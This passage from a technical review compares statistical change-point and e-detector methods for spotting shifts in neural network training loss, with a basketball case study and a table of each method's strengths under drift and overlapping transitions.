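where m is the highest acceptable expected loss, s limits the noise, and λ > 0 sets the size of rise that the detector responds to fastest. This factor works if, given the past, the expected loss is at most m and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A falling loss satisfies the first condition however it falls, so the decline causes no false alarms. An alarm also has a clear meaning, because the team has stated in advance what counts as acceptable.

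As with the upper CUSUM, a fixed limit becomes less useful as the loss falls further below it. A limit that follows a forecast of the loss would avoid this, and small forecast errors are harmless as long as the forecast stays above the true expected loss.

Autocorrelation needs similar care because the condition applies to the expected loss given the past. If the correlation between successive losses is 0.5, a loss two standard deviations above the mean raises the expected next loss to one standard deviation above the mean, which may exceed m. The team would have to set m high enough to allow for this or chart prediction errors instead.

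A cautious choice of s slows detection. For a guaranteed run length of 1.1 million steps, detecting a one-sigma rise above m takes about 28 steps if s is correct, but about 111 steps if s is twice the true value, even with the best λ. Shin and colleagues handle unknown shift sizes by averaging e-detectors with different values of λ. Unlike the run-length guarantee, their bounds on the delay assume that the data after the change are stationary and independent of the earlier data.

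They tested the method on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied in mean and spread between seasons. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that an average of −1 or less was in control. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised its alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

A related e-detector compares two streams and allows them to drift, as long as both have the same distribution at any given time. Step times from two identical machines doing the same work might meet that condition. Both could rise with the workload without causing false alarms, but a slowdown in only one would count as a change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the framework to cases where the old and new distributions are both unknown and come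 from the same broad class.

### Comparing the methods

Results marked "theorem" in the table are proved under the method's other assumptions, those marked "experiment" were observed on real or simulated data, and those marked "inference" follow from the method's formulas or from calculations like those above.

| Method | Number of regimes unknown | Transitions overlap or are gradual | Level drifts within a regime |
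|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a fixed baseline | Run-length guarantee needs no count (theorem) | Opposite shifts can cancel (inference) | A false alarm every 20,000 steps instead of every 1.1 million (inference) |
| *K2-Horizon* z-score | Needs no count (inference) | Merges spikes fewer than three steps apart (inference) | Follows the drift but misses slow faults (inference) |
| PELT | Count depends on the penalty (inference) | Turns a long ramp into several breaks (inference) | About 20 segments for one steady decline (inference) |
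| Capped-loss segmentation | Right count in long records with independent noise (theorem) | Cannot report very short segments (theorem) | Splits a steady decline, like PELT (inference) |
| DeCAFS | Count depends on the penalty (inference) | May treat a slow ramp as drift (inference) | Accurate on wandering levels, false changes on a slow wave (experiment) |
| Hidden Markov model | BIC can select several states for one smooth path (inference) | Cuts a gradual change into states (inference) | About 11 states for a straight line with 1,000 checkpoints (inference) |
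| Bayesian online detection, standard or robust | Needs no count, but the hazard acts as a penalty (inference) | Can split a ramp into short runs (inference) | Splits a decline into short runs (inference) |
| Self-normalised segmentation | Right count if regimes are long enough (theorem) | Unreliable when regimes are shorter than the smallest window (experiment) | Tolerates a steep straight decline but not one that flattens (inference) |
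| Conformal martingale | False-alarm limit needs no count (theorem) | Detected a gradual rise in anomalies (experiment) | False-alarm limit no longer applies (inference) |
| E-detector | Run-length guarantee needs no count (theorem) | Guarantee holds whatever follows the change (theorem), but the delay is unknown | Guarantee survives any drift defined as in control (theorem) |
| Reference curve from scaling collapse | Needs no count (inference) | Shows a gap but not how many changes caused it (inference) | Removes the shared decline, and dated one slow fault (experiment) |

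For live monitoring of a rising loss, the e-detector holds up best because failed assumptions do the least damage to its false-alarm control and to what its alarms mean. Its detection delay depends on how tightly the team can set m and s. It doesn't estimate how many changes a finished run contained, and the methods that do all need roughly constant levels or a good model of the drift. For counting changes in a stream with outliers, capped-loss segmentation of the difference between the run and a reference curve looks safest, with a larger penalty if the noise is correlated.

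These recommendations rest on theory and on data from other fields. There seem to be no published evaluations of capped-loss segmentation, self-normalised tests or e-detectors on neural network training logs. Conformal martingales also appear untested on a training loss with its expected curve removed. The existing comparisons on training data are among the three standard charts in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, between Titsias and colleagues' frozen-checkpoint method and Bayesian detection, and between Karlov and Kravatskiy's dimension estimate and simple rules. All used small networks. None varied the spacing of known transitions to find when a detector starts to merge them, or measured false alarms over a run as long as those of the largest language models.
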